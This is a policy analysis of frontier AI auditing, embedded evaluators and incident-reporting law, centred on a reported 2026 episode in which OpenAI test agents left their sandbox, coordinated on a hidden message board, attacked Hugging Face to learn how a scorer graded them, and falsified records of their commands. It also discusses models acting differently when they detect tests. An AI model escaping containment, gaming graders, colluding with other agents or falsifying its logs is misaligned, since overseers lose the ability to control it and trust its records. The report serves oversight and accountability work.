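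*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) concludes that publication alone can't justify trust in the most capable systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. It calls for outside experts to examine the secret material and publish conclusions others can rely on, as financial auditors do.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose that 2 percent of copies go through with a single approval, despite the two-approver rule. If an auditor checks 50 copies picked at random from the log, each has a 98 percent chance of being in order, so the chance that the auditor finds no failures is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. With a sample of 150, that chance drops to 0.98^150, or about 5 percent.

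An auditor who wants a 95 percent chance of catching at least one failure needs a sample size of about 3 divided by the failure rate, or about 3,000 cases for a control that fails once in a thousand times. A computer can compare that many log entries with a list of approvals in seconds, so an auditor with the complete log may not need to sample. Sampling matters for questions that take human judgement, such as whether the second approver read the request or just clicked a button.

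Finding no unapproved copies in a sample of 150 suggests that the failure rate is probably below 2 percent. If staff copy weights 5,000 times a year, nearly 100 of those copies could still lack proper approval.

The sample is much weaker evidence that the rule would stop a capable attacker, because it measures how the control works in ordinary use, when almost everybody is trying to follow it. A thief would look for cases where the control fails. They might take over both approvers' accounts, and the log would show two valid approvals. Or they might copy a backup that the rule doesn't cover, which even a check of every log entry would miss because the copying would never be logged.

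The log may also be wrong. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined records of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but auditors can no longer assume that AI agents leave their own records unaltered.

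Evidence that a developer's security can keep attackers out has to come from people who try to break in. A failed attempt shows only that one team, with a certain amount of skill and time, didn't succeed. A developer that wants to claim protection against state hackers would need testers with roughly the same abilities.

### Obstacles to an outside check

The developer usually decides what outsiders may examine. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a rule requiring two approvers works perfectly on one group of servers, even though another group, outside the agreed scope, has no such rule. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities often have limited model access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

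An earlier version of SB 53 would have made outside assessments somewhat easier to judge, with little extra work for developers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the July draft required each transparency report to disclose how much time and access outside assessors had before deployment, whether they were independent, and what constraints the developer had placed on their work or on what they could reveal. The enacted law requires developers to disclose only the extent of the assessors' involvement. A developer can therefore comply by stating that two outside groups tested the model, even if one group had three days and no right to publish.

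Confidentiality limits what an auditor can pass on. In May, METR (2026) published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of AI systems that automate research. Anthropic's argument relied substantially on material the public could not see, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a staff survey. METR explained that Anthropic had shared some of this material with it in other collaborations, and it tried to mark where such evidence had informed its conclusions. Readers still had to trust METR's account of this evidence, though that is better than having only Anthropic's. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out.

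Payment creates another problem. An audit firm that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to upset it, and a developer that can choose between firms can choose a lenient one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* that "the problem, as always, is money". Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping around for favourable auditors, and that people moving between a developer and an auditor observe a waiting period. They also want new ways of paying for audits, but don't treat the problem as solved.

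Few organisations can do this work. CNBC describes "a handful" of small groups, mostly nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, helped investigate OpenAI's agents, and now has staff working inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. If METR's methods consistently missed a kind of problem, that could affect what the public learns about both companies.

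A good audit can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks" because developers constantly adjust their models, filters and surrounding software. They propose that every finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, a finding about a biology filter might lapse when the developer retrains the filter, while a finding about who sits on the safety committee could last a year.

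Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI on how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. A model that refuses to hack when it recognises a test might not refuse during real work. This possibility weakens the evidence for safeguards that rely on the model's own good conduct, though not for those, such as disk encryption, that work the same way whether or not an auditor is present. It is also a reason to examine records of actual use as well as test scores.

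### Levels of assurance

Because audits vary widely in depth, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a reader should place in each audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system's properties. At the higher levels, they accept less on trust and examine the whole organisation.

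AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look more broadly at company-wide risks. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally impossible for now. At AAL-4, the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

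For the two-approver rule, an auditor near the bottom of the scale might read a log that the company had prepared. A more demanding auditor would extract the log independently and interview the approvers. At the top, the auditor would also have to establish that the company hadn't forged the log or hidden a second copy of the weights. The scale would be useful even if no auditor reached the top, because "independently audited" can now mean anything from an afternoon reading documents to weeks of work inside the company.

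Brundage and colleagues' proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They want an accreditation scheme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accountants of US public companies. Several of the listed contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get more work if governments followed this advice. The advice may still be right, but lawmakers should also hear from people who would have to pay for the audits.

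A compliance review is a narrower check of whether a company follows its own safety framework. The outside reviewer does not necessarily judge whether the framework is any good. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) argues, citing Homewood et al. (2025), that openness about models used inside a company lets outsiders find breaches of its framework. The paper also cites an older finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. It recommends that companies publish high-level summaries and share sensitive details with regulators and trusted outsiders through secure channels.

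Two examples suggest that deep access to developers' systems is worth the effort. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers had access to non-public versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters and found "universal jailbreaks", which work on many different requests. The companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. These checks tested whether a safeguard would reduce the risk, and a compliance review could easily omit that test.

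### What the laws require

The legislature dropped annual audits from SB 53 that would have checked whether large developers followed their own safety protocols. The Assembly committee that proposed the audits set a 2030 start date to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. There is a reasonable case for the delay, because a duty to hire an auditor achieves little if nobody competent is available. But the duty would also have created the demand that makes such firms viable. Without it, that demand depends on developers choosing to hire auditors.

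Illinois has the strongest requirement of the three states. From 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of becoming a large frontier developer, a company must retain an independent third party for an annual audit, according to the National Law Review. The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. The developer presumably pays the auditor, so the rule on conflicts probably refers to other interests, such as owning shares in the company.

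The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and evaluate "substantial compliance" with the Act, which in ordinary legal usage means meeting the essential requirements despite minor lapses. If a developer's framework required two people to approve every copy of its model weights, and the auditor found that they had approved 98 percent, the auditor might well decide that the developer had substantially complied with its framework. That would be sensible for a bookkeeping rule, but a single bad copy of model weights can be enough to cause serious harm, so the audit would be more useful if the auditor also explained what happened with the other 2 percent.

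The Illinois audit also depends on how specific the developer's framework is. If a developer promised only "strict internal controls", the auditor would have little to measure against. The duty to assess internal controls may help, because an auditor can report a weak control even if the developer never promised a better one. But the Act, as the National Law Review summarises it, doesn't call for simulated attacks, so an auditor could establish that a safeguard exists and usually works without finding out whether it would stop an attacker.

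Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must send a redacted version and a high-level summary to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, and publish both. The public will therefore see an outside auditor's conclusion about each company once a year, although the developer can redact some of the reasoning.

New York's amended law has no audit requirement. In California, Governor Newsom signed two bills on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify that developers had reduced risks to an acceptable level. Certification was voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. AB 1405, as introduced, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report misconduct by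 them. Neither bill, in its original form, required developers to hire an auditor. They addressed the shortage of auditors and the question of who would oversee them, which had been the committee's reason for waiting until 2030. If certifiers compete for business, developers may choose the least demanding one, a risk Brundage and colleagues describe.

Since August 2026, Article 92 of the EU AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the company has supplied too little information to assess compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. This avoids two of the usual problems, because the company neither chooses the evaluator nor sets the scope. But the Commission doesn't have to evaluate every model or follow a fixed schedule.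 The power is likely to be most useful when officials already have a reason for concern, and they need enough expert staff to recognise one.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry

In August 2026, the public got its most detailed independent account so far of what AI agents did inside a developer's systems. Although no law required it to, OpenAI had let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the July attack on Hugging Face.

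The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three two-day visits. They could investigate only events from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local's statement that OpenAI limited them "to 18 days" refers to this period, not the time they spent at OpenAI. OpenAI chose 26 June because, it said, an agent first gained administrator access to an internal software store that day, and 13 July because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. This period excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' continuing intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Nearly all the records the investigators saw date from 7 July or later.

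OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, about which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last of these. They agreed to exclude everything else, including:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
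- how far the security breach had spread;
- whether OpenAI had investigated and repaired the problem properly;
- how the behaviour had arisen in training;
- whether it was part of a broader pattern.

Because of this scope, the inquiry tested none of the four claims about any safeguard. It showed that the agents' intended isolation had failed, because they had found a way to communicate. But it couldn't determine why OpenAI's defences had missed this or whether its repairs would work. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

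Within those limits, the access was considerable, and it improved during the inquiry. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of intrusion. In a draft, they noted the gaps, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, with some overlap, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The transcripts included the models' raw written reasoning. The investigators also received the contents of the message board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

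They used the two separate records to check whether OpenAI had given them enough data. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the collection captured a little over 90 percent of the activity itself. An auditor of weight access could similarly compare approval records with the storage system's own log.

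The investigators couldn't run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers, and they had to request data instead of retrieving it themselves. There was so much data that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack on a small scale. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and in one case failed to make clear that another agent's actions were plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators say they can't rule out that the model lied to them. They also say, convincingly, that nobody could have read so much material in six days without it.

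OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the high-level scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations of the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report, so they paraphrased others. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement is useful because readers can at least see that the investigators don't think they were censored.

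METR took no payment from OpenAI, though the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They stand by their conclusions, but admit they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. A company can decline to invite such investigators back, which it couldn't do if the law had sent them.

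The public nevertheless learned things that an ordinary report would probably have left out. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer graded their test, and less to steal the answers. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat. Hundreds worked on large shared projects, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Greenblatt (2026) called the exercise an "excellent precedent" in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR had asked for more in a proposal it published in July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents,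 run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same. An evaluator who stays for months can follow a model through training and notice problems that nobody thought to put in a contract. The two companies have since carried out their promises quite differently.

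Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, an awkward choice because Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

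In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a three-tier system. Groups in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. The top tier, which so far contains only METR, adds employee-level access. Anthropic compares this tier to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly apt because bank examiners have legal powers, while Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR.

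OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The detail about conversations with staff comes from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

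| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | OpenAI approves contacts in advance; if other employees get in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
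| Publication | Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Using what staff say | No special condition reported | OpenAI must formally confirm the information, or Apollo must establish it independently |
| Explaining the limits | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain how redactions or refused confirmations affect its conclusions |

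Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's proposal for such assessments. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

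Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss problems. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, objects more broadly in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak with employees it hasn't already approved. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods, some of which match the advice in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

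Restrictions on conversations with staff matter because employees often know which questions an outsider has failed to ask. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who saw their colleagues dismissed may be less willing to talk to assessors, even approved ones.

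Mowshowitz thinks the four projects are worthwhile and the assessors well chosen, but he points out that none of the projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, Apollo might discover that a model tried to evade its monitors, but no one would check whether two people approved each copy of the weights. Illinois's audits are meant to check that kind of compliance, but they don't begin until 2028.

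## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face attack

A legal duty to report incidents depends less on a company's goodwill than evaluation does, because evaluators inside a company see only what it lets them see. If a framework promises that no employee acting alone can copy model weights, and one does, the state could learn from a mandatory report that the promise had failed. But the duty covers only events the law defines as incidents, and California's definition is narrow.

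### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- **Weight theft or tampering.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
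- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes true and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and it doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

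If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model and nobody gets hurt, the developer doesn't have to report a critical safety incident, even though its security measures were meant to prevent exactly this kind of theft. The state might learn of the theft only after somebody used the stolen model to injure people, and only if the developer connected the two events.

According to the online explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments to the bill added the condition of death or injury. SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain a wider version of the weight-theft category that also counts property damage. This version helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't extend the developer's duty to report.

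An incident counts as catastrophic harm only if it alone causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. For loss of control, a single injury, such as a broken arm, would be enough. Deception is the only category that requires no harm, so only reports of deception can alert the state before somebody gets hurt.

### Deadlines and confidentiality

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later. Because the 15 days start at discovery, a company that monitors its models poorly may report an incident much later than one that monitors them closely.

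If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, SB 53 requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The rule doesn't cover other events that pose the same risk. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network and could switch off the ventilators, but hadn't yet harmed anyone, the rule would apply only if the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to call the hospital, though any sensible company would.

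Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only developers' reports. Like the internal-use summaries, all these reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, though officials may share them within government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Officials may therefore learn from a report that a company's published account is wrong while the public continues to rely on it. The legislature justified the exemption on the grounds that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is persuasive while a security flaw remains open, but less so once the company has fixed it.

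### The attack and the four categories

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The agents first tried to leave the test environment around 9 July and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents had found a secret message board and that 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing days later, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July.

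SB 53 can apply to the attack even though OpenAI had not released the main model involved, which it describes as a research model "not intended for public release". The law defines a frontier model by computation, regardless of whether it has been released.

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the attack, so it does not meet the legal definitions of weight theft or loss of control, which require one. OpenAI may well have lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense. Its witness at the August hearing, John Lindsay, said "loss of control" had "technical and legal meanings" and declined to classify the event until the company had finished investigating.

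The attack matches part of the definition of catastrophic harm, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and apparently evaded their developer's control. But no public account suggests damage near $1 billion. Stolen data could count toward that figure, since SB 53 includes intangible property, but Lindsay told the hearing that OpenAI had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

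The remaining category is deception. The Institute for Law & AI, which reaches the same result on the other three, thinks the attack may meet some elements of this one but finds it "far less clear" that the attack meets them all. The institute notes that the models tried to pass OpenAI's test by cheating, which bears on whether they deceived the company. But deceiving a scorer doesn't obviously subvert a company's controls or monitoring. The falsified activity records that the METR and Redwood inquiry found are better evidence, since developers rely on such records to see what their agents are doing.

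### Does the evaluation exclusion apply?

The exclusion for evaluations in California's law is narrower than two news accounts suggest. KQED writes that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local similarly describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. But the exclusion appears only in the deception category, so a developer would still have to report a model that injured someone during a test. It also covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

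KQED describes a test from April that fits the exclusion better. A researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message, to see whether it could defeat its containment. OpenAI's agents had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

OpenAI could reply that getting around security controls is a form of hacking, so a test that rewards hacking is bound to elicit it. If a court read "this behavior" that broadly, the exclusion might apply. But that reading would let a developer leave out most deception that occurred during cyber tests, where deception is especially likely to appear. Under SB 53, courts must construe the law liberally in line with its purposes, which favours the narrower exclusion. Some of the relevant conduct also took place outside any evaluation. OpenAI says that a message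 board emerged during training runs in May and June, although its agents were mostly meant to stay isolated from one another.

The exclusion therefore probably doesn't apply. It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI in a manner that demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law doesn't specify the baseline for the increase, and there are arguments on both sides.

OpenAI's best argument is that the deception itself must demonstrate the risk, and the falsified records that investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The company told the hearing that unusual conditions, including reduced safeguards and a very persistent internal prototype, together made the attack possible. It said none of this was representative of the models it sells. Hugging Face's own analysis found that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, though far more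 slowly, according to a Politico article quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the hearing.

The state's best response is to point to the message board. If the agents used it deceptively to get around their isolation, the deception helped hundreds of them take part in an attack that no human directed. Lindsay himself said the incident showed that AI can now conduct a complete cyberattack autonomously. It would have been reasonable for OpenAI to decide that it had no duty to report and for the office to disagree.

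### The hearing on 10 August

The 15-day reporting deadline, if it applied, had passed by the time two Assembly committees met to discuss AI and cybersecurity. It would have fallen on 5 August, counting from OpenAI's public account on 21 July.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's new reporting portal had received anything. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at the Office of Emergency Services, replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. He didn't explain which threshold he meant, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

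Bauer-Kahan then listed the reporting requirements as she understood them: the computation used to train the model, the company's finances, and either 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Snow did not correct two mistakes in her list. The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer regardless of revenue, and a loss of control is reportable if it causes even one injury. Neither of them mentioned deception. The background paper also left it out, describing the law as covering incidents that result in "death, bodily injury, or more than $1 billion in damages".

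The office may have privately considered the deception category and rejected it, but its public explanation fits only the other three categories. The outside investigators did not publish their findings on falsified records until later in August, so before then officials could have known about those records only if OpenAI had told them.

Snow acknowledged that the state had learned about the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through voluntary disclosures. After the OpenAI news, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. Snow's office has since briefed developers on their duties under SB 53 and is preparing procedures for handling serious reports.

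### Reactions

A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This describes the law fairly, and the limit is sensible. The state's AI specialists don't need a report if a criminal steals an OpenAI employee's laptop. But the critics were asking about much rarer events. Snow himself had told the hearing that these incidents differed from ordinary cyber threats because no human had directed them. A rule could require reports of intrusions by a developer's own AI agents and still exclude nearly all everyday security problems.

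Bauer-Kahan's doubt about whether anyone is complying with SB 53 is harder to assess. Several companies have published frameworks, but incident reports are confidential. An empty reporting portal could mean that nothing reportable happened, that companies missed an incident, or that they read the definition of a reportable incident narrowly. She thought the state had probably learned more from the voluntary disclosures than it would have through SB 53.

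Voluntary disclosures can't replace a duty to report, because each company decides what to disclose and when. Mission Local reports that in early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. The public had not heard about the incident for more than three months. KQED also points out that just because other developers haven't reported any escapes doesn't mean they have had none.

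Witnesses from both companies were open to broader rules. Lindsay said that OpenAI supports mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threat policy at Anthropic, suggested that the state reconsider how much training computation brings a model under SB 53, because one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model. The law encourages but doesn't require incident reports for such models.

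### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the attack "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's text largely supports him. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm" in any of several ways, including a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls. Neither required injury or deception. Agents that leave their test environment and break into another company fit both descriptions fairly well. Jon Iwry (2025) of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab notes that SB 1047 set a 72-hour deadline, so OpenAI would also have had less time to report.

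But "critical harm" meant harm on the scale of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at one company did not demonstrably increase the risk of anything so large, much as it could argue under SB 53's deception category. It could also have said that its staff had asked the agents to hack, though not to attack Hugging Face. Wiener is probably still right, because a containment failure on this scale is easier to connect to a larger catastrophe than falsified log entries are.

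It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argues that the bill would have let the state start work on mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have advanced state AI policy by about two years. Nobody can test these claims, and an audit in 2026 might have missed the flaws that the agents exploited. Two members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they didn't regret opposing the bill. Khanna prefers federal regulation.

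Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Wiener told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong but doesn't think the work is finished.

### The same event under other laws

| | What a developer must report | Main deadline | Would the attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents in the four categories | 15 days after discovery | Arguably, as deception |
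| New York's amended RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents, under definitions taken from California | 72 hours | Arguably, as deception |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents in similar categories | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that one occurred | Arguably, as deception |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | Probably, if the Code covers the models involved |

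New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines than California, but their definitions of a critical safety incident are not much broader. If OpenAI had concluded that the attack was not a critical safety incident, a 72-hour deadline would have made no difference. The deadline does start running earlier in Illinois. According to the National Law Review, a developer there must report once it has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait for an investigation to settle every detail. It must also send the report to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who enforces the law and so gets the facts directly.

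Under the European Code, a signatory's deadline for first reporting an incident depends on the type of harm and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The deadline is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, followed by a final report.

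A cyberattack by a company's own model fits the cybersecurity category even if it causes no injury or billion-dollar loss. But European duties apply to models on the European market, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI could therefore argue that the rules did not cover that model. The AI Office could reply that GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, had also taken part, although on a small scale. Even if OpenAI had to report the attack, the AI Office would have had to keep the details confidential.

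### Changes to the threshold and the first annual summary

California does not appear to have changed its definition of a critical safety incident since the attack. The 2026 session bills that Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* highlights deal with other subjects, such as children's online safety, data brokers and AI auditing. Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that lawmakers questioned AI executives and experts at another hearing in late October and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards. In November, Singer and colleagues still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

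OpenAI's August proposal wouldn't necessarily have changed the reporting threshold either. As Engadget quotes it, the amendment describes conduct very like the Hugging Face attack and would require monitoring models for it, but would not make it reportable.

The Department of Technology's annual review covers which models and developers fall under SB 53, but not what counts as a critical safety incident, so it won't fix that definition by itself. Snow told the August hearing that his office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. His office can by regulation accept a federal reporting scheme in place of California's if the federal standards are substantially equivalent or stricter, but SB 53 doesn't give it a similar power to add new kinds of incident.

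From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 doesn't require a list of near misses or of events that companies decided not to report. With so few frontier developers, even a short anonymized description of an unusual incident could identify the company. If the office keeps to the position it took in August, its first report does not have to mention the Hugging Face attack.

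## Regulators, penalties and enforcement so far

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but SB 53 does not let it penalize a developer for filing a false report or failing to file one. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is responsible for that. In November 2026, he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the front page of his complaint cites two laws much older than SB 53.

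### Who can act on a bad report

A missing report is the easiest fault to prove. If a large developer releases a frontier model without a transparency report, anyone can see that it isn't on the company's website, and SB 53 treats the failure to publish it as a violation. A missing internal-use summary is harder to spot because only the Office of Emergency Services would notice, and it would then have to tell the Attorney General. Proving that a report is false usually takes evidence from inside the company. A vague report may not break any Californian rule, in which case there is little anyone can do beyond criticizing it.

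| Body | What it can obtain | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Whistleblowers' reports; documents, by subpoena | Sue for civil penalties |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports; internal-use summaries | Share incident reports within government |
| California Department of Technology | No reports from developers | Recommend changes to the law's definitions |
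| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports; internal-use summaries; frameworks, if it makes a rule requiring them | Pass material to the Attorney General; make further disclosure rules |
| New York Attorney General | Documents, under general investigative powers | Sue for civil penalties |
| Illinois emergency management agency | Incident reports; internal-use summaries; redacted audit reports from 2028 | Leave enforcement to the Attorney General |
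| Illinois Attorney General | Incident reports; redacted audit reports from 2028 | Sue for civil penalties |
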